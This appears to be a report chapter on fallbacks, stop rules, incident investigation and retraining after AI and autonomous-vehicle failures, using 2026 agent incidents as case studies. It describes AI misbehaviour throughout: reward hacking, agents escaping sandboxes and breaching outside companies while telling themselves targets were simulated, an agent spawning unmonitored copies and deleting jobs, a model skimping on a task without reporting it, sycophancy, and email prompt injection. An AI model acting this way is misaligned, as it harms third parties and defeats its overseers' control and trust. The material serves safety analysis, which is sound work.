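Declining to answer is safe if the user knows that the system has declined and can wait or get an answer elsewhere. A hospital program that passes a doubtful X-ray to a radiologist meets these conditions during the day, but perhaps not at night, when a radiologist may be unavailable. A software agent may leave the user unaware by doing part of a job without reporting that it left out the rest. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that make a model misbehave. Claude only refined existing methods, and Anthropic did not notice until it reviewed the notebook by hand three days later.

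A system with reduced function keeps working but does less. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of the Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, gives the example of a driverless train whose laser sensor fails. The train can continue with cameras alone if it slows down and keeps further from possible obstacles. Similarly, the rover that could safely travel at 13.4 m/s when it detected obstacles 20 metres away would have to slow to about 6.4 m/s if it detected them only 5 metres away.

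This works only if the remaining sensors detect every obstacle at the shorter distance. According to the chapter, a detector with an average accuracy of 99.99 per cent might still consistently miss people in wheelchairs. Slowing down makes a collision with an undetected person less severe but doesn't prevent it.

Stopping a system completely is safe if it can reach a state in which it can stay and nothing depends on it to keep running. A car stopped on a motorway is still in danger. An agent that halts halfway through moving 400 files may leave other programs unable to find them. An attacker can also trigger a stop, for example with a sticker that a train's detector mistakes for an obstacle. If an agent has started ten copies of itself, halting the original leaves the copies running. OpenAI is developing a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or type of evaluation.

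Rollback works if the earlier version doesn't have the fault, so developers need to know when the fault appeared. In February 2026 Anthropic undid three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was earning a reward intended for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned this behaviour. It also changed the training tasks, because the original ones would probably have taught the model to do it again.

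An older version also lacks the repairs developers have made since, and going back to it does not undo what the newer version did. A company that rolls back its agent still has to recover any files the agent deleted. *Planning for Mistakes* therefore recommends designing actions so that people can reverse them, for instance by keeping a document's history.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over out of traffic, a standard fallback after a minor collision, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

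Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical causes. They reported in January 2024 that the taxi's software had lost track of the woman and wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the vehicle. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. Quinn Emanuel also criticised Cruise's leadership and its dealings with regulators, because staff who showed officials a video of the collision had not pointed out the dragging.

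In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise said in the recall notice that a car might pull over when it should stay where it was, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. The new software would have kept the car stationary in the October collision. Cruise estimated that without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a million miles of test driving would have had at most about a 10 per cent chance of including one.

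Pulling over is safe only if the car has correctly detected what is beside, in front of and underneath it. A collision is evidence that it may not have, so the fallback depended on the car's perception when it was least trustworthy. Staying put requires much less information. Another vehicle may hit the stationary car, but a person has time to look at the camera images or walk over to the car before it moves again.

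### Handing over to a person

A handover is safe if the person has enough time, can find out what is happening and has working controls. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a train that waits in front of an obstacle and calls an operator, possibly a remote one, if the obstacle has not moved after 20 seconds. The operator can take a minute to understand the situation because the train has already stopped. A driver who has to take over a moving car has much less time.

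*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers need to resume control from a car that is driving itself. In a simulator, 26 people took over at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. Drivers who had been watching the road took a median of 4.6 seconds, and those who had been reading took 6.1. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, in which the car would have covered about 800 metres. People would presumably react faster in an emergency, but a designer who allows only the median time gives half of drivers too little.

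Drivers also need time to recover their skill after they take the wheel. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

Drivers who are watching the road can still crash if they trust the car too much. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this on a track. Participants supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes, then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in their path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, because they expected the car to deal with it. With so few drivers, the true rate could be anywhere between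 about 19 and 39 per cent, but even 19 per cent is far too high for the driver to serve as the main safeguard.

The more reliable a system becomes, the less practice people get at correcting it and the less they expect to have to. Frequent alarms are also a problem, as with Claude Code's approval requests. *Planning for Mistakes* therefore recommends interrupting people only when a mistake would be serious or the model is unsure, provided these interruptions are not too frequent. If a person cannot respond in time, the system should put itself in a safe state before asking for help.

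### Who can stop a run?

Staff who supervise software agents may have more time than a driver, but they often have to decide whether the danger is real. On 27 June 2026, a security tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to a security evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

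In August OpenAI described a new rule for responding to alerts from the monitors that examine its agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

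Under this rule, staff have to justify continuing a run, not pausing it. The June alert was accurate, because an agent was scanning the network. If OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, knowing that the scan came from an evaluation would not have been enough to justify continuing the run.

A simple calculation supports this default. Let C be the cost of a pause, H the cost of the harm it would prevent and p the probability that the alert is real. A pause is worthwhile when

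pH > C.

If the harm would be 200 times as bad as pausing the system, staff should pause it whenever the alert has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being real. Half an hour of inconclusive investigation is unlikely to bring the probability below that.

However, agents can do a lot of damage before the deadline. Responding could take an hour if OpenAI uses the full 30 minutes to notify staff and they use another 30 to investigate. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a specially built dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35, and within 29 minutes working credentials for Hugging Face's systems were on a message board that the agents shared. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but that estimate is based on a known incident, and the next one may give less warning. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody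 answers a page. Pausing immediately and letting people decide whether to resume would be faster, but every false alarm would then interrupt the work.

The deadline may also encourage staff to dismiss alerts too quickly. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which kept those tasks in use for longer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissal. OpenAI's requirement of conclusive evidence should help, provided someone later checks a sample of the dismissed alerts.

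When OpenAI published the rule, it was still defining levels of severity and clarifying who decides to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to its leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety, but neither is suited to responding to an alert at night. The person on call therefore needs the authority to stop a run without asking anyone. A restart can wait for more senior approval, because waiting is usually safe once the run has stopped.

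Stop rules are also weaker if the organisation can change them when they become inconvenient. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic thinks its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may be more precise, but thezvi argues that companies should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule, especially when a model is about to cross it. He would like them to honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless.

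### Checks before a run

Some of these decisions become unnecessary if testers find the fault before the run begins. In incidents in 2026, Anthropic's models reached real systems from test environments. The company then asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of checks.

Testers should first verify the isolation. The model examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, and it runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends repeating the test many times, because an evaluation may include thousands of runs. If a model finds a way out once in 1,000 attempts, ten trial runs have a 1 per cent chance of revealing the weakness, while 3,000 have a 95 per cent chance.

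Testers also confirm that the task can be solved. If the target is offline, an agent may look for another way to complete the exercise, which can take it outside the permitted area. Running a known solution inside the sealed environment would reveal a missing file or dead link before the agent encounters it.

Every prompt states which targets, actions and network connections are permitted. A monitor receives the same information, so it can end the run and alert a person if the agent goes beyond these limits. The limits have to be specific because, in one of Anthropic's incidents, the imaginary target had the same name as a real website.

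These checks address the faults in Anthropic's own incidents well, but they work only if outside testers carry them out. A record of a sandbox test and its result gives Anthropic more assurance than a commitment to verify the sandbox.

### Staged release and control of changes

A system that passes its checks can still fail in use, so developers often release it to a small group first. The size of each later stage should depend on what the previous one established. If a rover completes 1,000 trips without a collision, its developers can be 95 per cent confident only that the collision rate is below about 0.3 per cent of trips. At that rate, a second stage of 10,000 trips would produce about 30 collisions, compared with about six in a stage of 2,000 trips.

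Anthropic also restarted its training in stages. It paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks, then resumed most of its training with a new monitor. Some tasks stayed off until people could review them, and others until the monitor was improved.

Changes need similar control, because a system may become quite different after it is approved. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use for faults such as reward hacking and wrong settings. Every repaired task had to pass a new review before returning to training. A freeze like this is expensive, and reviewers will still miss faults they don't recognise.

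### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a failure that none of these stop rules would have caught. The company first released models with its biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on conversations from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even a relatively unsophisticated attacker.

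The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges, so no alert reached anyone who could have stopped the traffic, and the countdown to a 30-minute deadline would never have started.

Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message the contractors and its own staff had sent through these platforms. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 conversations from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. How reassuring this is depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed.

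Staff could have noticed the problem much earlier from the lack of alerts. The platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day, which would have produced about 200 false alarms a day at the rate of Anthropic's redesigned classifiers, one in 2,000. Contractors' conversations differ from ordinary ones, so the real number might have been quite different, but zero would have been suspicious. A daily drill would have been a more direct check. Staff could send a test request through every route to the model, using one that should trigger the classifier, and check that the system both blocks and records it.

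Drills can also test people. An organisation can plant a false but realistic alert at night and measure how long it takes for someone to respond and for every copy of the agent to stop. This matters because a fast response can conceal slow detection. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, with no blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the access had already been open for several weeks.

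Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low, and now thinks other undiscovered gaps of this kind are more likely. One such gap had already appeared elsewhere when, according to thezvi, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents without permission checks or monitoring, and staff found out only after it had deleted other people's computing jobs.

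## How does an organisation find out what went wrong, and why?

An organisation can investigate an adverse event only after someone notices it, and nobody noticed Anthropic's missing filter for eleven months. Events come to light in several ways:

- Monitors. A security tool detected the scan of OpenAI's research network in June 2026, for example.
- Users. Someone complains about a wrong answer or a missing file. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that OpenAI's users can attach a conversation's identifier to a complaint, which leads staff to the right record.
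- Staff. An employee sees something odd and reports it, but the report has to reach someone who can act. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) points out that an OpenAI team saw models communicating without authorisation in late May 2026, but nobody escalated the matter.
- Outsiders. Security researchers discovered that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it.
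- Searches of old records. Staff learn about a new kind of failure and check whether it has already happened to them.

### What to record

Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on news articles and voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues explain that these usually leave out what an agent read and how it reasoned, so outsiders often can't establish the cause. They recommend that developers keep much fuller records, including the following:

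| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Version of the model and the software around it, with a log of changes | Whether a recent change introduced the fault |
| Everything the model received, including standing instructions, requests, files and web pages | Whether an instruction was unclear or malicious |
| The model's reasoning and actions, with times | Where the run went wrong |
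| Each tool call, with the reply, any errors and the tool's state before and after | Whether the agent or the tool failed |
| Permissions, and how the agent got them | What the agent could reach, and who allowed it |
| Random seeds and other settings | Whether the failure recurs in a replay |

The rover's log would record camera images, the monitor's scores, every command from a person, the actions the learned controller proposed, and the actions the rover carried out. Without a record of the proposed actions, investigators couldn't tell whether the learned controller or the backup had steered the rover into a wall.

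These records contain private information, so developers can't keep all of them for ever. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an agent does riskier work such as making purchases. A month is long enough for most complaints but not for a search of old records. One of Anthropic's incidents took place in January 2026 and was discovered in August, by which time records kept for only 30 days would have been deleted.

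### Severity and near misses

Organisations grade events to decide whom to tell, how quickly, and how much work to put into the investigation. A simple scale for the rover might run from a close pass, through damaged goods and minor injury, to death. It helps to grade each event twice, once for the harm it caused and once for the harm it could plausibly have caused. A rover that knocks over an empty crate has done little damage, but if it never detected the crate, it might not have detected a person either.

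The two grades can rank events differently. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw the most serious impact in the incident where Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database of real users' records. But Anthropic was most worried by the incident where Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages, so the harm was limited, but the model had ignored strong evidence that its targets were real.

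Near misses are worth recording because they are more common and less harmful than accidents. Suppose the rover averages one collision and 60 close passes a month. If close passes fall to 20 after a repair, the improvement is almost certainly real. A month without a collision would be weak evidence of improvement, because an unrepaired rover would go a month without one more than a third of the time. Counting close passes works only if they have the same causes as collisions and staff don't stop reporting them for fear of blame.

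METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, treated two attacks on its own systems as near misses and spent more on security as a result. In one, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. In the other, attackers stole an access key and used up a substantial amount of paid credit. The second attack caused a small loss, so it was not strictly a near miss, but it revealed a weakness that could have cost more.

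### Three ways to analyse one collision

Suppose the rover hits a stack of pallets at half past six on a foggy morning. Its learned controller did not detect the pallets, and neither did the backup, which uses the same camera. The runtime monitor signalled fog, but the operator dismissed the alarm, as she had dismissed dozens of false ones that week. Her supervisor knew about the false alarms. A month earlier, to meet a delivery target, a manager had moved the rover's first trip from eight o'clock to six without telling the developers.

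A fault tree starts with the accident at the top. Investigators write the events that could have caused it underneath, and join them with AND if all were necessary or OR if any one was enough. They repeat this for each event until they reach faults they can check. The rover accident could happen only if the controller missed the pallets AND the backup missed them AND nobody stopped the rover. Nobody would stop the rover if the monitor raised no alarm OR the operator dismissed the alarm.

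Engineers can then add probabilities. Suppose that in fog the controller and the backup each miss one stack in ten, and nobody stops the rover half the time. If these failures are independent, the chance of a collision is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200.

But if fog on the shared camera makes both controllers miss the same stacks, the chance is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or one in 20. Drawing the camera as a single fault beneath both branches shows this connection. Fault trees work best for events that either happen or don't, and they have no obvious place for the manager's decision, which sent the rover out in more fog without breaking anything.

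The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which the aviation industry uses, divides causes into four levels:

| Level | The rover's collision |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The operator dismissed a correct alarm |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Frequent false alarms had taught her to ignore them |
| Unsafe supervision | Her supervisor knew this and let the trips continue |
| Organisational influences | A delivery target took priority over the tested conditions |

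The upper levels of HFACS keep investigators from blaming the operator and ending the investigation there. But because HFACS is built around human error, it offers little help in working out why a neural network missed the pallets.

Nancy Leveson's systems approach treats safety as a problem of control. An accident means that the people, rules and machines meant to keep the system within its limits failed to do so, even if every part worked as designed. Investigators draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. For each controller, human or automatic, they work out its responsibilities, the information it had, and why its action made sense at the time.

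In the rover's case, the developers were responsible for the operating conditions but had no way to learn about the new hours. The manager assumed that the rover's approval covered the whole day. The operator never found out which alarms had been correct, so she had no reason to take this one more seriously. This analysis suggests two fixes that a better camera would not provide: the developers approve any change of hours, and the operator learns the outcome of each alarm. The analysis also takes longer, because investigators have to interview people throughout the organisation.

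### Causes specific to AI agents

Ezell and colleagues adapt such methods to AI agents by grouping causes under three headings. The software agent that nearly sent a supplier its competitors' prices has causes under each:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include training data, learning methods, standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. In this case, the developers had designed the action reviewer to work without seeing the contents of files.
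- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. The company kept every supplier's orders in one spreadsheet, and the employee's request did not mention confidentiality.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The agent treated hidden rows as if they had been deleted. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

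The causes under each heading would be fixed by different people. The developers could have a separate monitor read outgoing files, while the company could give each supplier its own spreadsheet. The framework only yields hypotheses, and investigators need records to test them. When Ezell and colleagues applied it to the Copilot flaw, they could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to recognise the malicious instructions or had recognised them and followed them anyway.

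### Why there is often no single root cause

If the backup had used radar, or the operator had stopped the rover, or the manager had left the timetable alone, the rover would probably not have hit the pallets. Investigators could call any of these three failures the root cause, but if the company fixes only one, the others remain. For example, a new camera would not stop the operator from dismissing the next alarm, perhaps one about ice.

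In a learned system, a failure may result from a combination of changes that are harmless on their own. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Several changes to its training had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI concluded that together they may have caused the flattery. Testing each change separately might not have revealed the problem. Ten changes can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and a developer can't train a large model that many times to find the combination responsible.

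### Anthropic's search for its own incidents

Anthropic ran into these difficulties when it investigated the 2026 security exercises in which Claude models reached real systems through internet access left on by mistake. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

Anthropic began searching on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs. Spot checks are unlikely to catch anything this rare. A random 1 per cent sample of the transcripts would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six runs.

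The search still missed an incident. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search quickly, and the agents overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the missing runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 per cent). Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. This is encouraging, but a search that misses half of such incidents would still have about a 6 per cent chance of finding all four. Claude was also reviewing its own family of models, and Mythos 5's reasoning had already misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

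### How replays changed the explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated, so the company inferred that they had attacked real targets by mistake. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes experiments to find out why a model took harmful actions. Researchers cut off a transcript shortly before a harmful step, edited the evidence in it, and let the model continue many times from that point. If a mistaken belief had caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should have stopped it.

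Signs that the target was real mostly didn't change whether Mythos 5 went ahead with its plan. In replays from the point where the model was about to commit to the plan, adding such signs raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent either way. A message stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, although in 22 per cent of these replays it looked for a simulated route instead.

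Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised only 1 per cent as real and described 72 per cent as simulated. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model often didn't address the question. But it suggests that Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly and that its earlier actions influenced its interpretation. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

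Replays also showed that one apparently reassuring outcome had been lucky. An internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but when researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

The exercises had other faults besides open internet access, and the models justified their actions in different ways:

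| Model | Other circumstances of the exercise | How the model explained its actions | What stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The task may have required publishing a package | The internet was simulated | An unambiguous statement that the host was real |
| Internal research model | The target shut down after 24 hours | The internet was a replica | Permission to end an impossible task |
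| Opus 4.7 | The fictional company shared a real company's name | The real company was part of the exercise | An explicit prohibition |
| Early Opus 4.6 | The model broke its target, and the command to give up did not work | The systems belonged to the exercise | Not yet tested |

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But the lack of it doesn't explain why the models kept going, so the company also searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning. Milder forms appeared in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0 per cent later, which suggests that training had not consistently rewarded them. Anthropic found no single root cause, but concluded that leaving out some tasks designed to teach appropriate limits had probably contributed.

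These findings are provisional. AI models graded most of the replays, and staff could not check every grade. The replays also began partway through a run, so the models may have been continuing misbehaviour already in the transcript. METR is conducting an independent investigation with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic's research was a separate project.

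### Months without detection

Casar criticised Anthropic for taking about three months to discover an incident from April, and argued that nothing in its account suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. A week later, Anthropic disclosed the January incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The affected organisations had not warned Anthropic either. Anthropic reached two of the first three, and neither had detected the intrusion.

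All four exercises came from Irregular, an Israeli security company, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Bloomberg reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the failures to human error and time pressure. He said the isolation had not been configured as intended because of a misunderstanding, and that the company had fixed the problem the same day.

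In HFACS terms, this explanation covers an unsafe act and a precondition but not supervision or the organisation, so it doesn't explain why nobody tested the isolation first. Bloomberg adds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all disclosed hacking incidents during tests that Irregular oversaw. The same configuration error might have caused several of these incidents. If so, routine checks before each company's tests would have provided several chances to find it. Casar also asked whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic from the exercises before 23 July, and wrote that Anthropic's reply did not address the question.

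### What happens to the recommendations

A diagnosis can help prevent further incidents only if someone acts on it. Pope and Sillito (2026) studied 477 incident reports from 2015 to 2024 at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, and compared the resulting changes with a random sample of other work. The incidents involved conventional software, but machine-learning systems also depend on servers, settings and alerts.

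Of the code changes made after incidents, 53.6 per cent went to the repository that holds Wikimedia's server configuration, compared with 11.6 per cent of other changes. The post-incident changes were usually small, with a median of six lines, and most often adjusted monitoring, alerts, logs or a database. Staff completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks that came from incidents and 61.6 per cent of other tasks, but much of this gap arose because more of the other tasks were duplicates or invalid. The study followed changes only as far as the code repositories, so it does not show whether they prevented further incidents.

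Tasks from incidents took a median of 68 days to close, and a quarter took more than 447 days. Other tasks took a median of 29 days. Staff gave the incident tasks higher priority, but priority had no measurable correlation with how long a task stayed open. Only the few tasks in the most urgent category closed quickly, in a median of 12 hours.

Some delays were unavoidable, because engineers were still working out what had happened or had to deploy one change before they could plan the next. In other cases, the work competed with new projects, or a task had no clear owner and people forgot about it. About 30 per cent of the recommended actions had no link to a task or code change, which makes it hard to check whether they were carried out. If a fault causes an incident once a year on average, it has about a 17 per cent chance of causing another within 68 days, and about a 71 per cent chance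 within 447 days.

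## How can an adverse event change a system's later behaviour?

An organisation that has diagnosed an adverse event can add a rule within minutes or spend weeks retraining the model. A rule protects people sooner, but retraining can also prevent related mistakes that nobody thought to forbid. The table runs roughly from the fastest route to the deepest. In it, "weights" are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

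| Route | Taken from the event | What changes | How far the lesson reaches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule or permission | The harmful action | The software around the model | Every case the rule covers | Variants get through, or the rule blocks useful work |
| Instruction or stored memory | A description of the mistake | The text the model receives | Cases the model recognises as similar | The model forgets the lesson or applies it too widely |
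| Rollback | The date the fault appeared | The whole model | Everything learned since that date | Old faults return, and the new one may recur |
| New training examples | The situation and the right action | The weights | Cases that resemble the examples | The model learns a superficial pattern |
| Penalty in the reward | A score for the harmful action | The weights | Situations the system reaches in training | The model learns to satisfy the scorer |
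| Repair of training tasks | The loophole that rewarded the fault | The tasks used in later training | Habits those tasks would have taught | Other loopholes remain |
| Direct editing or unlearning | The knowledge or internal pattern involved | Selected weights | Everything that relies on them | Related abilities suffer, or the knowledge returns |

### Rules, instructions and rollback

Suppose nobody had stopped the software agent that was preparing a supplier's order summary, and it had sent the spreadsheet with competitors' prices in hidden rows. The company's quickest response would be to block every outgoing spreadsheet that contains hidden rows. Software enforces this rule, so it works even if the agent repeats the mistake. But the agent could still paste the full table into an email or leave the prices on a second sheet.

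A broader rule, under which a person approves every file that leaves the purchasing folder, covers these variants. But it also creates more approval requests, which people tend to stop reading. Changing the agent's permissions so that it can open only a file of this supplier's orders works better here, because the agent then can't leak any other prices.

A classifier that guards a model can also learn from an event, without any change to the model. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Anthropic researchers proposed using a few examples of a new jailbreak to block others of the same class soon after detecting it.

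An instruction can cover more cases than a rule. For example, "Before sending a file outside the company, check that it contains only the recipient's data" applies to emails and slides as well as spreadsheets. But an instruction works only if the agent remembers it and recognises when it applies. This one should also mention hidden data, because it may not help an agent that believes filtering a spreadsheet removes the other rows.

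An agent with a stored memory can record a lesson after an adverse event and read it before each new task. The lesson may be wrong, however. For example, if the agent records that suppliers must not receive spreadsheets, it will refuse to send them a legitimate summary in a spreadsheet. Anyone who can write to the memory can also plant a false lesson. A person should therefore approve each entry that affects safety and remove it once it no longer applies.

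Rollback would probably not help the company, because earlier versions of the agent may never have learned to check for hidden rows. Rollback suits faults that training recently introduced, such as the reward hacking that led Anthropic to undo three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training in February 2026.

### Turning one event into a training set

The leaked spreadsheet provides one training example, which is too few to show the agent what was wrong. It might learn to distrust that supplier, or to avoid spreadsheets altogether. Developers can build a more informative set in four steps:

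1. Label the event. They mark the step that caused the harm and write down the right action. Opening the full spreadsheet was necessary, so only the upload gets a bad label. The right action was to create a new file with this supplier's orders.
2. Collect or generate similar cases. They search old records for other uploads, and invent cases with hidden columns, second sheets or long email threads. They also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the supplier's name.
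3. Add cases where the same behaviour would be right. The company's auditor may need every supplier's prices, and some hidden rows contain only formatting.
4. Mix in ordinary work, so that the model keeps its other skills, and hold some cases back for testing.

Without the cases from the third step, a model that refused every upload would get a perfect score on the new examples. If half the examples call for an upload, the same model would get only half right.

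The variety of benchmarks also matters. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested ways of training language models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. Improving a model's score on a single benchmark did not produce a repair that generalised, so they used three to five benchmarks from different sources for each failure. Larger training sets did not improve the scores.

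Developers can often get the right answers from the model itself. Suppose the agent leaks prices during a long task but correctly identifies the hidden rows when asked only about the file. Developers can train it to act on that answer during the long task. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 74 per cent of the methods used the model's own outputs in some way.

New examples can have little effect when added to many old ones, because training favours common cases. The National Academies suggest giving more weight to errors that could cause severe harm. If developers add 600 examples to 60,000 old ones, the new ones make up about 1 per cent of the total. Counting each new example ten times raises their share of the training loss to about 9 per cent.

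Adding the incident report itself to the training data is riskier. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but did not demonstrate it. This increased or decreased reward hacking, depending on the documents. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that a report about agents leaking files could teach a model that agents like itself leak files.

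### Learning from a person's corrections

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert. The rover's developers could record a skilled driver steering it around the yard and train its controller to predict her actions. But she never gets too close to the pallets, so the recordings don't show how to recover when the rover does. Once the controller makes a small error, the rover is in an unfamiliar position, where another error is more likely.

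Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how fast such errors can accumulate. Suppose a trip has T steps, and the controller chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. It has T chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T later steps. If each spoiled step costs at most 1, the extra cost can be as high as

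T × ε × T = T²ε.

For a trip of 1,000 steps with one error in 10,000, the limit is 100. Doubling the length of the trip quadruples the limit.

Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the situations the system reaches:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and developers train a first controller on the recordings.
2. The controller drives, and the rover records each situation.
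3. The expert labels each one with the action she would have taken.
4. Developers add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the controller and repeat from the second step.

After the last round, Ross and colleagues keep the controller that does best in validation. In early rounds the expert can drive part of the time, because a poor controller may otherwise spend most of a trip in situations that a better one would never get into. They found that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros*.

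DAgger limits the accumulation of errors because the training examples include the aftermath of the controller's own mistakes. Let ε now be the error rate in situations the controller reaches, and u the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost over the whole trip is then at most

uTε.

If the expert can recover with a penalty of 5, the limit for the same trip and error rate is 5 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5, and doubling the trip's length only doubles the limit. DAgger doesn't guarantee an error rate this low. If the camera can't distinguish pallets from fog, the controller will keep making errors however many labels the expert provides.

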